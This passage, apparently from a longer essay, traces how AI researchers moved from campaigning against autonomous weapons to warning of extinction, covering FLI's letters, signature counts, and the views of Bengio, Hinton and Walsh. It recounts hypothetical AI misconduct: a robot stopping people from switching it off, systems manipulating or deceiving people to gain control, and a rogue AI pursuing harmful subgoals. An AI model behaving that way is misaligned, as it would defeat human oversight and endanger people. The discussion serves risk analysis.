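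The companies did not pause, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted. FLI's next large appeal, published on 22 October 2025, was a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. This removed one weakness of the pause letter, because the prohibition would last until the conditions were met rather than for a fixed number of months. FLI did not specify who should impose the prohibition or who would judge whether scientists agreed.

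The statement does not mention autonomous weapons. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which announced it, mentions national security only in general terms, as one of the risks. It also quotes Russell, who said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", though he may have meant that companies could lift the prohibition themselves by showing that their systems were safe.

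The 2026 declaration is much longer, with 33 principles on subjects from monopolies to chatbots that make children dependent on them. A coalition that FLI had gathered met in New Orleans in January and published the declaration on 4 March. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), Aguirre, by then FLI's president, called the movement an immune response to Silicon Valley's race to replace humans. The supporters included trade unions, teachers, actors and evangelical Christians, so AI researchers were now a small part of the alliance.

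*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, returns to weapons in one clause. Under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", the coalition rejects AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Under the usual government definition of such weapons, the clause covers an AI system that controls nuclear missiles but not one that controls small armed drones. Under Aguirre's 2020 definition, a large enough swarm of those drones would also be a weapon of mass destruction. The declaration does not define the term, so its supporters can read the clause either way.

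The declaration also uses the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", but applies it to AI systems in general instead of to each use of lethal force. It now means that people have the authority and ability to understand, guide and override these systems. A drone that selects its own human targets would meet this standard if its owner understood it and could call it back.

Another principle is that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". In 2018 FLI's signatories had agreed that nobody should ever delegate the decision to kill. Read literally, the newer principle would let a general delegate that decision if he chose to. The coalition was surely not thinking of generals, and few of its members would want this. But the weapons campaign's central demand loses much of its content when people turn it into a rule for all AI.

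The old objection about accountability carried over better. The declaration's supporters want to stop anyone from using an AI system to avoid legal responsibility, and to make it possible to find out who is to blame when a system does harm. Human Rights Watch had asked for much the same in 2012 for cases where robots kill unlawfully.

FLI continued to campaign against autonomous weapons in these years. It employs a head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir, who endorsed the declaration. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin that November. By then FLI worked mainly through diplomats on weapons and through mass appeals on general AI.

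### Signature counts and methods

FLI lets the public sign most of its letters online, so the totals reflect publicity as well as expert support. Counts marked 2024–25 in the table come from an FLI list whose newest letter is from February 2024 and which does not yet include the October 2025 statement.

| Letter | Early count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 letter on AI | – | 11,251 (2024–25) |
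| 2015 weapons letter | More than 12,700 (29 July 2015) | 34,378 (2024–25) |
| Asilomar principles | – | 5,720 (2024–25) |
| 2018 weapons pledge | 2,400 people and over 160 organisations (18 July 2018) | 5,218 (15 August 2026) |
| Pause letter | 27,565 (5 May 2023) | 31,810 (2024–25) |
| Superintelligence statement | More than 700 (22 October 2025) | 134,015 (15 August 2026) |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | More than 100 people (4 March 2026) | – |

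By these figures, the weapons letter has slightly more signatures than the much better-known pause letter, though people had eight more years to sign it. Only about 1,700 of the weapons letter's first signatories were AI or robotics researchers. Far fewer people signed the pledge, perhaps because it committed them to more, and its total had already reached 5,218 by the time of the 2024–25 list.

Other counts of the pause letter's signatures are higher. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that more than 50,000 people had signed within two months, nearly twice FLI's figure for early May. FLI may have counted only the names it had checked. The 2025 statement gained signatures fastest. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 names at the launch, and FLI announced more than 15,000 the same day. The total had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for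 AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

FLI used many of the same methods for both causes. It collected researchers' signatures before going public, so that journalists could report on a large group of experts from the first day. In 2023 it wrote personally to hundreds of researchers weeks in advance. It timed announcements to events, usually conferences where the researchers had gathered, as in Buenos Aires and Stockholm. The pause letter came out about a week after the release of GPT-4.

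Celebrity signatories attracted readers who would not read an appeal by computer scientists alone. Hawking, Musk, Noam Chomsky and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the weapons letter. Ten years later Wozniak signed the statement on superintelligence, along with Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The disadvantage is that the famous names get most of the attention. Struckman and Kupiec began their study because the public knew the opinions of Musk and Tegmark but hardly anyone else's.

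### Who signed what

The table below covers six appeals, five by FLI and the extinction statement of May 2023. The names for the extinction statement come from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. A question mark means the signature is unconfirmed, not that the person refused. "Organiser" marks FLI's leaders where they presented an appeal and their own signatures are unconfirmed. "No" appears only for the 2026 declaration and means the name is not among the endorsers published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

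| Person | Weapons letter 2015 | Weapons pledge 2018 | Pause letter 2023 | Extinction statement 2023 | Superintelligence statement 2025 | Declaration 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max Tegmark | Yes | Organiser | Yes | ? | Organiser | Yes |
| Anthony Aguirre | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Organiser | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
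| Yoshua Bengio | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | ? | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demis Hassabis (DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | No |
| Toby Walsh | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | No |
| Yann LeCun | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | No |
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No |
| Steve Wozniak | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | No |
| Stephen Hawking (died March 2018) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |

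The source for Tallinn's signature on the 2025 statement is a report by DIGIT. The table omits the 2017 Canadian weapons letter, so Hinton appears to have taken no part in the campaign against autonomous weapons.

Russell is the only one of the twelve with a confirmed signature on all six. The overlap between the causes is also strong among FLI's founders, as expected, since they ran both campaigns. The twelve are prominent people chosen because their names appear repeatedly, so the table cannot show how often an ordinary signatory of the weapons letter later signed the pause letter.

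### Tegmark's account of the two dangers

When Tegmark announced the weapons pledge in 2018, he said that AI had huge potential to help the world and that people should "stigmatize and prevent its abuse", which included autonomous weapons. On this view, people can ban such weapons without giving up AI, much as most people want to ban nerve gas but keep chemistry.

By 2023 Tegmark was objecting to the way companies developed AI. About a month after signing the pause letter, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that competition between companies and between countries was driving the pace. He blamed "Moloch", a name some writers on AI take from the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and use for pressures that drive people towards a result none of them would choose. A company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't. Several signatories who sympathised with the developers made the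 same point to Struckman and Kupiec.

This is close to the reasoning of the weapons letter, that if one major power pressed ahead, the rest would follow. The fear of a race is the clearest connection between Tegmark's statements on the two subjects, and it explains why he wanted rules that would bind all competitors at once, whether armies or companies. His concern that a very capable AI system would be dangerous was separate and, judging by his warnings of 2014, older.

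In October 2025 Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". FLI's own poll supports a weaker claim. It found that 5% favoured the existing, unregulated development of AI, and Tegmark apparently counted everyone else as opposed to the race. On a question closer to his statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

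He also lost faith in voluntary promises. In 2018 he was excited that AI leaders were "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect". In February 2026, after the US Department of War issued an ultimatum over an AI company's red lines, he said people's safety and basic rights must not depend on a company's internal policy and asked lawmakers to write the red lines into law.

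## Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton: from the 2017 weapons letter to the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, when most computer scientists thought they would never work. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun. Both called for a ban on autonomous weapons more than five years before they warned that AI might drive humanity extinct.

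### The letter to Justin Trudeau

On 2 November 2017, less than two weeks before a round of Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, five Canadian researchers sent an open letter to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Ian Kerr, a professor of law and ethics at the University of Ottawa, signed first and dealt with the press. Bengio and Hinton signed next, followed by Richard Sutton and Doina Precup, who study how machines learn from rewards. More than 200 members of the Canadian research community supported the letter at first, according to the University of Ottawa's *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada*, and the number later passed 650.

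In *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Kerr, Bengio and colleagues placed weapons without meaningful human control on "the wrong side of a clear moral line". They objected to machines deciding whether a target is legitimate and whether to kill it. They also repeated a warning, which AI and robotics companies had sent to the CCW that August, that autonomous weapons would let armies fight on a larger scale than ever and faster than people can comprehend. An officer might still formally approve attacks at that speed, but would have no time to think about them.

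Kerr told journalists that delegating such decisions crosses the line "no matter which side builds or uses them", and that efficacy alone could never justify it. Unlike the objection about accidents, this one does not weaken as machine vision improves. But someone who cares only about the number of deaths will ask why a human decision matters if a machine would kill fewer civilians. The five researchers did not answer that question, but presented the line as clear and moved on to what Canada should do.

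They wanted Trudeau to announce at the Geneva talks that Canada supported a ban, becoming the 20th country to do so, and to work with other states on a new international agreement. They cited the Ottawa Treaty, the ban on landmines that Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, initiated in 1996, and reminded Trudeau that his father had first appointed Axworthy to the cabinet. The example suited a medium-sized country, which can lead negotiations without a large army. But supporters of the landmine ban had secured it outside the CCW, and the five did not say whether Canada should be ready to leave that forum again.

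Kerr and colleagues also thanked Trudeau for investing in AI and told him that Canada would be known as a leader in the field only if it considered the technology's legal, ethical and social implications as well. Hinton commented that researchers should promote AI's positive uses by supporting a ban. None of them mentioned superintelligence or extinction.

Bengio, who had co-founded the company Element AI, signed the August 2017 letter to the CCW. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* quotes his warning that weaponizing AI could "hurt the further development of AI's good applications". Russell had feared a similar backlash in 2015. Both men assumed the public would blame the whole field for what armies did with AI.

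In July 2018 Bengio signed FLI's weapons pledge. So did Element AI and the Vector Institute in Toronto, which Hinton advised, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio among Canadians signing global pledge against AI weaponry*.

### What they thought of the larger danger before 2023

In January 2016 Bengio thought people were grossly overestimating progress in AI. Interviewed by Knight (2016) in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, he joked that the field should be called artificial stupidity. In response to fears of an AI system that would improve itself until nobody could control it, he said machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in very specialised ways. He agreed that people should discuss the eventual consequences of AI, but for the foreseeable future he worried less about computers taking over than about misuse, and his first example was "bad military uses". He also mentioned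 manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

A year later he attended FLI's conference at Asilomar. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he agreed that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference. He found Russell's technical proposals inspiring, but he thought most speakers had concentrated on AI systems that do things their makers did not intend and had said too little about people who use AI unethically. A talk on military AI alarmed him because he had not realised that armed forces were already playing with words to hide how they used AI in weapons. Conn also noted that Bengio had signed the open letter on autonomous weapons, so he had joined that campaign before the letter to Trudeau.

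Misuse remained his main public concern for the next two years. In March 2019 he told a reporter he was worried about killer robots getting into the wrong hands (The New York Times, *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’*, 2019). In an interview *Nature* published a few days later, he said the most worrying work was "not happening in broad daylight". Common Dreams (2019) reported that he meant work by military laboratories, security organisations and companies that serve governments or the police.

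By then he also knew the case for worrying about loss of control. He had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*, and in 2019 he took part in an online argument that a reader later collected as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals would have the same intermediate aims. Russell's example was a robot that fetches coffee. It has a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off before it delivers the coffee, even though nobody designed it to want to survive. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would build such a machine without safeguards.

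Bengio tried to mediate between LeCun and Russell. He wrote that nobody could be sure of solving the problem of machines with the wrong goals, but that it seemed reasonable to think people would solve it. He suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not, given what was at stake. He also thought the others had mostly neglected the risk that one foolish or greedy person might release a dangerous system even if safe designs existed. Such a system would not need to be superintelligent to worry him.

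Bengio therefore took the problem seriously in 2019 but did not think it was urgent. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023, he wrote that he had understood Russell's arguments intellectually but had not taken in what they meant for him and his career. He still expected AI to turn out well "with some adjustments", and his two examples were a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and regulation against discrimination. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away to him, and he was glad that other people studied its safety.

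Hinton said less about the subject in these years. For a 2018 book of interviews, the writer Martin Ford asked him about risks other than military weapons. Hinton said he was worried about another kind of misuse, people using AI to manipulate elections, and gave the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica as his example (reproduced in pbokelly, 2019, *An excerpt from Martin Ford's excellent Architects of Intelligence*). He later told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer" to worrying about AI's risks.

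### What changed Bengio's mind

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes, and he found some. But within a month or two he grew more impressed, because it had largely mastered language and could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4, released the following March, reasoned better still. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably changed little in the basic design and had mostly used more computing power and more or better data.

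Bengio had spent over two years on a method that he hoped would give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, which he considered their main deficiency. He reasoned that if ordinary methods had already come so far, human-level AI might be much closer than he had assumed. His estimate fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He gave his earlier estimate as 20 to 100 years in June 2023 and as decades to centuries that August, and he told The New Yorker Radio Hour that most AI researchers had expected human-level intelligence in perhaps 50 years.

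Bengio also adopted an argument Hinton made in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023. People share information through speech at about 39 bits a second, while computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. A machine that used the same principles as human intelligence would therefore surpass it.

Another reason was that somebody with modest skills could turn a harmless language model into a dangerous one with a few instructions or a little extra training, at almost no cost. A program called Auto-GPT had just shown that users could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. When Bengio read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable.

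Bengio describes the change as painful because it meant questioning the value of his own work. He often thought of his 20-month-old grandchild. He told Time that it was like believing you have acted well all your life and then learning you have been building a bomb. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost", but he objected that he had never said so.

### Hinton's reasons

Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he had left Google. He left partly because he was 75 and partly because he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said, in an interview quoted by The Christian Science Monitor (2023). He added that Google had acted very responsibly.

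Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. After studying the large language models that Google and OpenAI had built, he decided that they were worse than the brain in some ways but far better in others, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2023) reported that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He now thought they were very close to doing so.

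Two observations persuaded Hinton, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, a report from a conference that month. The first was that the models have far fewer connections than a human brain yet know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person, which suggests that they may have a better way of learning. The second was that many copies of a model can run on different computers and immediately share what each one learns, whereas teaching a person quantum mechanics is a long and painful process.

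Hinton worried that people would let AI systems create their own subgoals, the intermediate steps toward a larger goal. Greater intelligence does not by itself make a machine dangerous, but gaining more control is useful for almost any purpose, and he expected a clever system to discover this quickly. Having read every novel and all of Machiavelli, it could manipulate people into acting for it, so it would not need a body or a weapon.

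Hinton mentioned weapons when he explained why it would be so hard to make very intelligent machines act for people's benefit. Researchers would have to do it "in a world where there [are] bad actors who want to build robot soldiers". Someone building robot soldiers would not want a machine that refuses to harm people, so even a complete technical solution would leave open the question of who would choose to use it.

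### How Bengio thinks a rogue AI could arise

On 22 May 2023, Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, set out his own argument as a series of hypotheses and claims. Hinton commented on a draft. Bengio calls an AI system potentially rogue if it acts autonomously and could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. The argument runs as follows:

1. Brains are biological machines, so people could in principle build a machine with human-level intelligence.
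2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, combine what all the copies learn, and read the whole internet.
3. Engineers already know how to train AI systems to pursue goals. They could therefore build a superintelligent system that does so and sets subgoals of its own.
4. That system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals guarantee the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Asked to fix climate change, for example, it might design a virus that kills much of the human population.
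5. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system has suitable goals. Once people know how to build superintelligence, somebody could therefore build a rogue one.

None of these five steps requires anyone to intend harm, and they establish only that a rogue AI is possible. Bengio brings in malicious people and armies when he explains why somebody might build one.

The fastest route to catastrophe that Bengio can think of is deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to destroy humanity, perhaps out of hatred or during a psychotic episode, obtains a superintelligent system and gives it that goal. Such people are rare and at present lack the means. A nuclear bomb requires a lot of money and expertise and destroys one city or region, but a published recipe for a rogue AI might let anyone with enough computing power cause a much larger catastrophe. Bengio points out that users found ways around ChatGPT's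 restrictions within months of its release.

People could also build a rogue AI by accident, and Bengio expects competition to make this more likely. An army seeking an advantage in cyberwar, or a company seeking a larger market share, may find that its AI systems perform better with more autonomy. He imagines a military system ordered to destroy the enemy's computer networks. To do so, it might seek more experience and data, and treat the enemy's people as obstacles. This would be loss of control, even though the system began as a weapon, because its commanders intended only to damage computers.

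Competition could have the same effect gradually. Thousands of engineers and hackers make small changes to AI systems, and their companies or armies keep the versions that perform best. Bengio compares this to evolution and expects it to favour systems that are more autonomous and better at deceiving people, even if no single designer chooses to build a dangerous one.

In June 2023 Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposed a way to put numbers on the danger. He asked experts to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society introduces no major new regulation:

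- PA, that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a medium-sized company can afford
- PB, that someone will then deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic
- PC, that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned
- PD, that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe anyway

The overall risk is then approximately PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD), where the middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two dangerous instructions occurs. If, for illustration, PA is 50%, PB 40%, PC 50% and PD 80%, the risk is 7%. It would still be 5% if nobody deliberately misused AI and 4% if nobody built a misaligned system, so solving either problem alone would leave more than half of the risk.

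The formula treats deliberate misuse and misalignment as independent, which is doubtful, since a society careless enough to allow one would probably allow the other. Bengio also suggests that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is true only if the danger is fairly small to begin with. If a million people have access and each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, a disaster is nearly certain. Cutting the number to a thousand people lowers the chance to about 1%, which is still a great improvement, but by a factor of about 100 rather than 1,000.

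The weakest part of the argument is PD, because by the time anyone can build a rogue AI, people may have other AI systems of similar ability to help stop it. Bengio accepts that these systems could help, but says their owners would first need to know how to make them safe. He is most concerned about a sudden improvement in method that puts one system far ahead of the rest. The group that has it would then control something very dangerous, and everyone else would have no comparable system to defend them. Much therefore depends on how abruptly AI improves, which Bengio does not claim to know.

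### How much the weapons campaign contributed

Neither man lists the weapons campaign among his reasons for changing his mind. Bengio credits ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton's argument about digital computers, and what he read about AI safety. By his account, when he was still optimistic, he saw a ban on autonomous weapons as one of the measures that would keep AI on a good course. Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that some risks, such as autonomous weapons, were "always very obvious" but that he was slow to recognise others, including the idea that machines would become smarter than people, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. This contrast suggests that he did not reach the larger fear by thinking about weapons.

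People do not always know why they changed their minds, and Bengio admits that biases probably affect his own thinking. Some evidence also connects his campaigning against autonomous weapons with his later fear of extinction. At Asilomar he heard about both military AI and Russell's work on safety, so the institute that organised the weapons letters also introduced him to people who worried about loss of control. In 2023 he returned to his long-standing concern with misuse when he discussed people who might deliberately build a rogue AI. The campaign may have accustomed him to thinking about what bad people would do with his inventions. But he had worried about misuse for years without fearing extinction, and the change in 2023 was in his estimate of how soon machines would surpass people.

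Hinton's work against autonomous weapons seems simply to have come before his warnings about general AI risk, while Bengio's probably contributed one part of his later argument without leading him to its conclusion.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Bengio is listed first among the prominent signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. He told The New Yorker Radio Hour that systems like ChatGPT might disrupt democracies in the short term and that people might lose control of the successors to these systems within years. He later wrote that the letter had at least got politicians talking about the danger.

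Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He was still at Google when it came out, and he did not want to criticise the company or its competitors in public until he had left. He also doubted that anyone could carry out such a request. At the conference that Brown attended, he said that stopping AI development might be rational but was naive to expect, because Google has to compete with Microsoft and the United States has to compete with China. Yet he told another interviewer that companies should not make their systems larger until they understood whether they could control them, which is close to what the letter's signatories wanted. He acknowledged that he had no plan for achieving this.

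Both men signed the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The statement, a single sentence of 22 words, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Obsolete describes Hinton and Bengio as the lead signatories. Next came Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the heads of other leading AI companies, along with hundreds of researchers and public figures.

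The sentence gives no explanation of how AI might cause extinction and no proposal for preventing it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said at the time that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. The omissions also let people sign who would have disagreed about almost anything more specific, such as whether the main danger was terrorists using AI to design a virus or a rogue AI. Bengio, who had just asked for a pause, signed, as did Altman, whose company would have had to stop work under it.

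This made the statement effective evidence that the fear was respectable, because two of the most famous scientists in the field shared it, as did the executives who were building the technology. The statement was much less useful to a government deciding what to do. An executive could agree that reducing the risk of extinction was a global priority and continue exactly as before, which he could not honestly have done after signing the pause letter.

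The 2023 statement also differs from the campaign against autonomous weapons in warning of "extinction". In 2017, Bengio and Hinton had objected to machines deciding who dies, an objection that applies to a single death. Drones alone could hardly justify the 2023 statement, since even Aguirre had not claimed that they could kill everyone.

### Their work from 2023 to 2026

Bengio continued to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, now with an additional reason. In the essay on rogue AI, he wrote that such weapons give an AI system autonomy and the ability to kill "from day 1". Without them, a rogue system might have to acquire weapons or persuade people to use them. He wanted countries to reduce weapons of every kind, since a rogue AI could turn any of them against people, and even hoped for a political system that would end war. These goals go far beyond what he and his colleagues had asked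 of Trudeau, and governments seem much less likely to agree to them.

Bengio brought the two subjects together again that November in *Militaries will use AI to wage deadlier biological and chemical warfare*. He began with drones that can recognise faces and pick out particular people, then discussed terrorists using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and finally machines with aims of their own. The most dangerous scenario he could imagine was an AI system that fires missiles autonomously, which he thought could happen within 5 to 20 years. He complained that the UN was moving too slowly towards a ban on autonomous weapons.

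Bengio proposed worldwide agreements to ban the military use of AI or, failing that, a treaty allowing inspectors to audit any laboratory whose work might help design dangerous weapons. He conceded that AI weapons are harder to check than nuclear ones, because software can be moved easily, silently and cheaply. He suggested starting with permits for using specialised chips, which advanced systems needed in large numbers. Permits would do more to control large AI systems than small armed drones, which can run on much less computing power.

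That same month, Bengio took charge of an international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition does not cover autonomous weapons, which he had campaigned against earlier.

Bengio also changed the direction of his research. He had written in May 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine would have a scientific understanding of the world but no agency. It could, for instance, help a doctor understand a disease without pursuing any aim of its own. In April 2025 he gave a talk whose title included the phrase "a Safer Path" (Bengio, 2025, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*). Two months later he launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation that works on non-agentic AI. If it succeeds, people will have a safer design, but they won't have to use it. Bengio had already warned that someone might build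 a rogue AI even after researchers had learned how to build a safe one.

Hinton has no comparable research programme and mainly tries to warn people. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) describes a campaign aimed at governments, companies and citizens, and he has also warned the US Congress. He still expects AI to bring great benefits, especially in medicine, where he thinks an AI family doctor could draw on the records of millions of patients. But autonomous lethal weapons remained on his list of pressing risks in May 2025, according to RNZ (2025).

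In September 2026, Bengio and Hinton co-wrote a paper with others on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, so progress keeps accelerating. Ten years earlier, an interviewer had asked Bengio about machines that improve themselves until people can no longer control them, and he had answered that nobody built AI that way.

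## Signatories of the weapons letters who took another course

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, organised several of the letters against autonomous weapons. He did not sign the pause letter, and he does not expect a superintelligence to wipe out humanity. Noel Sharkey, who had been warning about killer robots for longer than Walsh had, said in 2023 that AI posed no existential threat.

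### The founders' letter of August 2017

Walsh was a key organiser of the letter that AI and robotics companies sent to the CCW in August 2017. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university, 116 founders of such companies, from 26 countries, signed it. The letter was the first joint position AI companies had taken on the weapons. Previously, only one, the Canadian robot maker Clearpath, had formally called for a ban. Governments were due to begin formal talks on the day the letter was released, but the UN had postponed them because a few countries had not paid their fees, as Conn (2017) explained in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*.

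The founders warned of a "third revolution in warfare". They feared that despots and terrorists would turn the weapons on innocent people, and that hackers would make them misbehave. The press release presented the letter as a demand for a ban, but at the end of the letter the founders pleaded only for governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". A government could have done that with rules well short of a ban. Most of the founders also gave up little by signing, since few if any companies were then making money from such weapons.

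Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath, who signed first, argued that autonomous weapons needed attention because they were about to arrive, while other possible forms of AI "still remain in the realm of science fiction". Elon Musk signed the same letter but took the wider danger more seriously, having said in 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat.

### Toby Walsh on the pause letter and superintelligence

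Walsh wrote in 2017 that he feared stupid AI more than smart AI, and he gave much the same reason for opposing the pause letter six years later. He told InnovationAus that the letter's signatories had the wrong argument, because the problem was "not that AI is too smart but too stupid". He also thought a pause would not work, and asked what six months was supposed to achieve. He wanted companies to release AI carefully, not to stop researching it.

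Walsh rejected the proposed pause and the reasons for it, but he agreed with the signatories on much of what should happen next. He worried that the profit motive was pushing companies to release systems too early, and he favoured open development under shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. The pause letter also called for shared rules and independent auditors.

An essay in Inside Story, whose writer had also declined to sign, took the practical objection further. It argued that companies would not stop voluntarily because too much money was at stake, and that governments would not force them to because they had never coordinated on anything like it. A campaigner for a weapons treaty can accept that last point only in part. Governments have agreed to give up landmines and chemical weapons, and in 2023 Walsh was still asking them to give up another weapon that some of them wanted.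 But a weapons ban takes one product away from armies, while the pause would have stopped the main business of several companies at once, so someone could reasonably think a ban achievable and a pause hopeless.

Walsh's fear of stupid AI is consistent with his campaign, because a machine that makes foolish mistakes is more dangerous when it is armed. That argument doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence, but it would weaken as machines improved, as Russell had pointed out about accidents. Walsh also said in the 2017 press release that AI could be used "to industrialise war". This second objection would still hold as machines improved, because more accurate weapons would be better suited to that use.

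By July 2025, Walsh's reasons for not worrying much about AI no longer depended on it being stupid. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, an opinion piece for China Daily, Walsh (2025) called it reasonable to suppose that AI would match and probably exceed human intelligence within the lifetime of today's children, and perhaps sooner. But he thought clever people overestimate how much intelligence matters, and wrote, "It's not intelligence that's the risk. It's power." He argued that AGI would have to operate within existing power structures, and that one person's AGI would have to compete with another's. He also pointed out that people still play chess, and play it better, decades after a computer beat the world champion.

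The chess comparison is weak because people who lose to a chess program lose only a game, whereas an AI system that outcompeted them for money, land or political influence would leave them with less of it. Competition between AGIs is a better argument, but Bengio says that other AI systems will protect people only if somebody knows how to make them safe. Two AGIs, like two armies, could keep each other in check and still do great harm to everyone around them.

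Walsh's distinction between intelligence and power is harder to dismiss. It also gives him a reason to oppose autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on the machines being stupid. If machines are dangerous only when they have power, people should be careful about what they let them control, and weapons are an obvious thing to withhold. Bengio holds the opposite belief about superintelligence but reaches the same practical conclusion, because he wants to deny a rogue AI any weapons it could use immediately. Walsh and Bengio differ on whether a very capable system could get power that nobody meant to give it. Hinton thinks it could, by manipulating people, while Walsh expects human institutions to get in its way.

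He developed this in a commentary of September 2026, reprinted as CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Walsh ranked five ways this might happen, from the least to the most probable:

1. A superintelligence kills people in some way they are not clever enough to imagine.
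2. A system with a badly specified goal, such as making paperclips, uses up the planet to achieve it.
3. AI designs and releases a biological weapon.
4. AI sets off a nuclear war.
5. People destroy their own society, with AI speeding up the process.

He put the first scenario last because superintelligence was "still perhaps some distance away", though he admitted that AI had recently solved one of the seven most famous open problems in mathematics, which might leave readers less confident. He answered the second by repeating that intelligence is not power. Anyone turning the planet into paperclip factories, he argued, would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters in front of the bulldozers. This is a good reply to concerns about a machine that pursues its goal in plain view, but it does not answer people who fear a system that hides what it is doing until nobody can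 stop it.

He took the third scenario more seriously, because Stanford researchers had just used an AI model to create 16 new viruses for at most a few hundred thousand dollars. According to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, which summarises the whole list, he offered the reassurance that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. But that tendency comes from natural evolution, and it might not constrain somebody who set out to kill as many people as possible.

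Walsh thought AI might start a nuclear war by getting into command systems that are supposed to be cut off from the internet, or by misleading an army with false intelligence. He estimated that the remaining warheads could still kill about half of humanity, mainly through famine. Aguirre had a catastrophe on that scale in mind when he argued that autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely. But Walsh's nuclear scenario depends on hacking or false intelligence, and none of his five scenarios is a swarm of armed drones.

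He considers the fifth scenario, a slow decline, the most probable. In it, people lose their jobs, stop being able to tell what is true, turn against each other politically and replace friends with artificial companions. His public work in 2026 concerned such problems. In a speech at Australia's National Press Club, reported by Information Age, he criticised the government for abandoning plans for dedicated AI laws. He also criticised companies for scams, the use of stolen writing and art to train models, and chatbots that agree with whatever a user tells them. He cited OpenAI's own figure that 1.2 million people a week sent ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. He feared that governments were repeating the mistake they had made with social media.

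Walsh's views have changed considerably since 2017. He accepts that AI may surpass people and could contribute to a disaster, and he wants strict laws. He has not accepted that a superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, and his case against autonomous weapons has never depended on that claim.

### Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro

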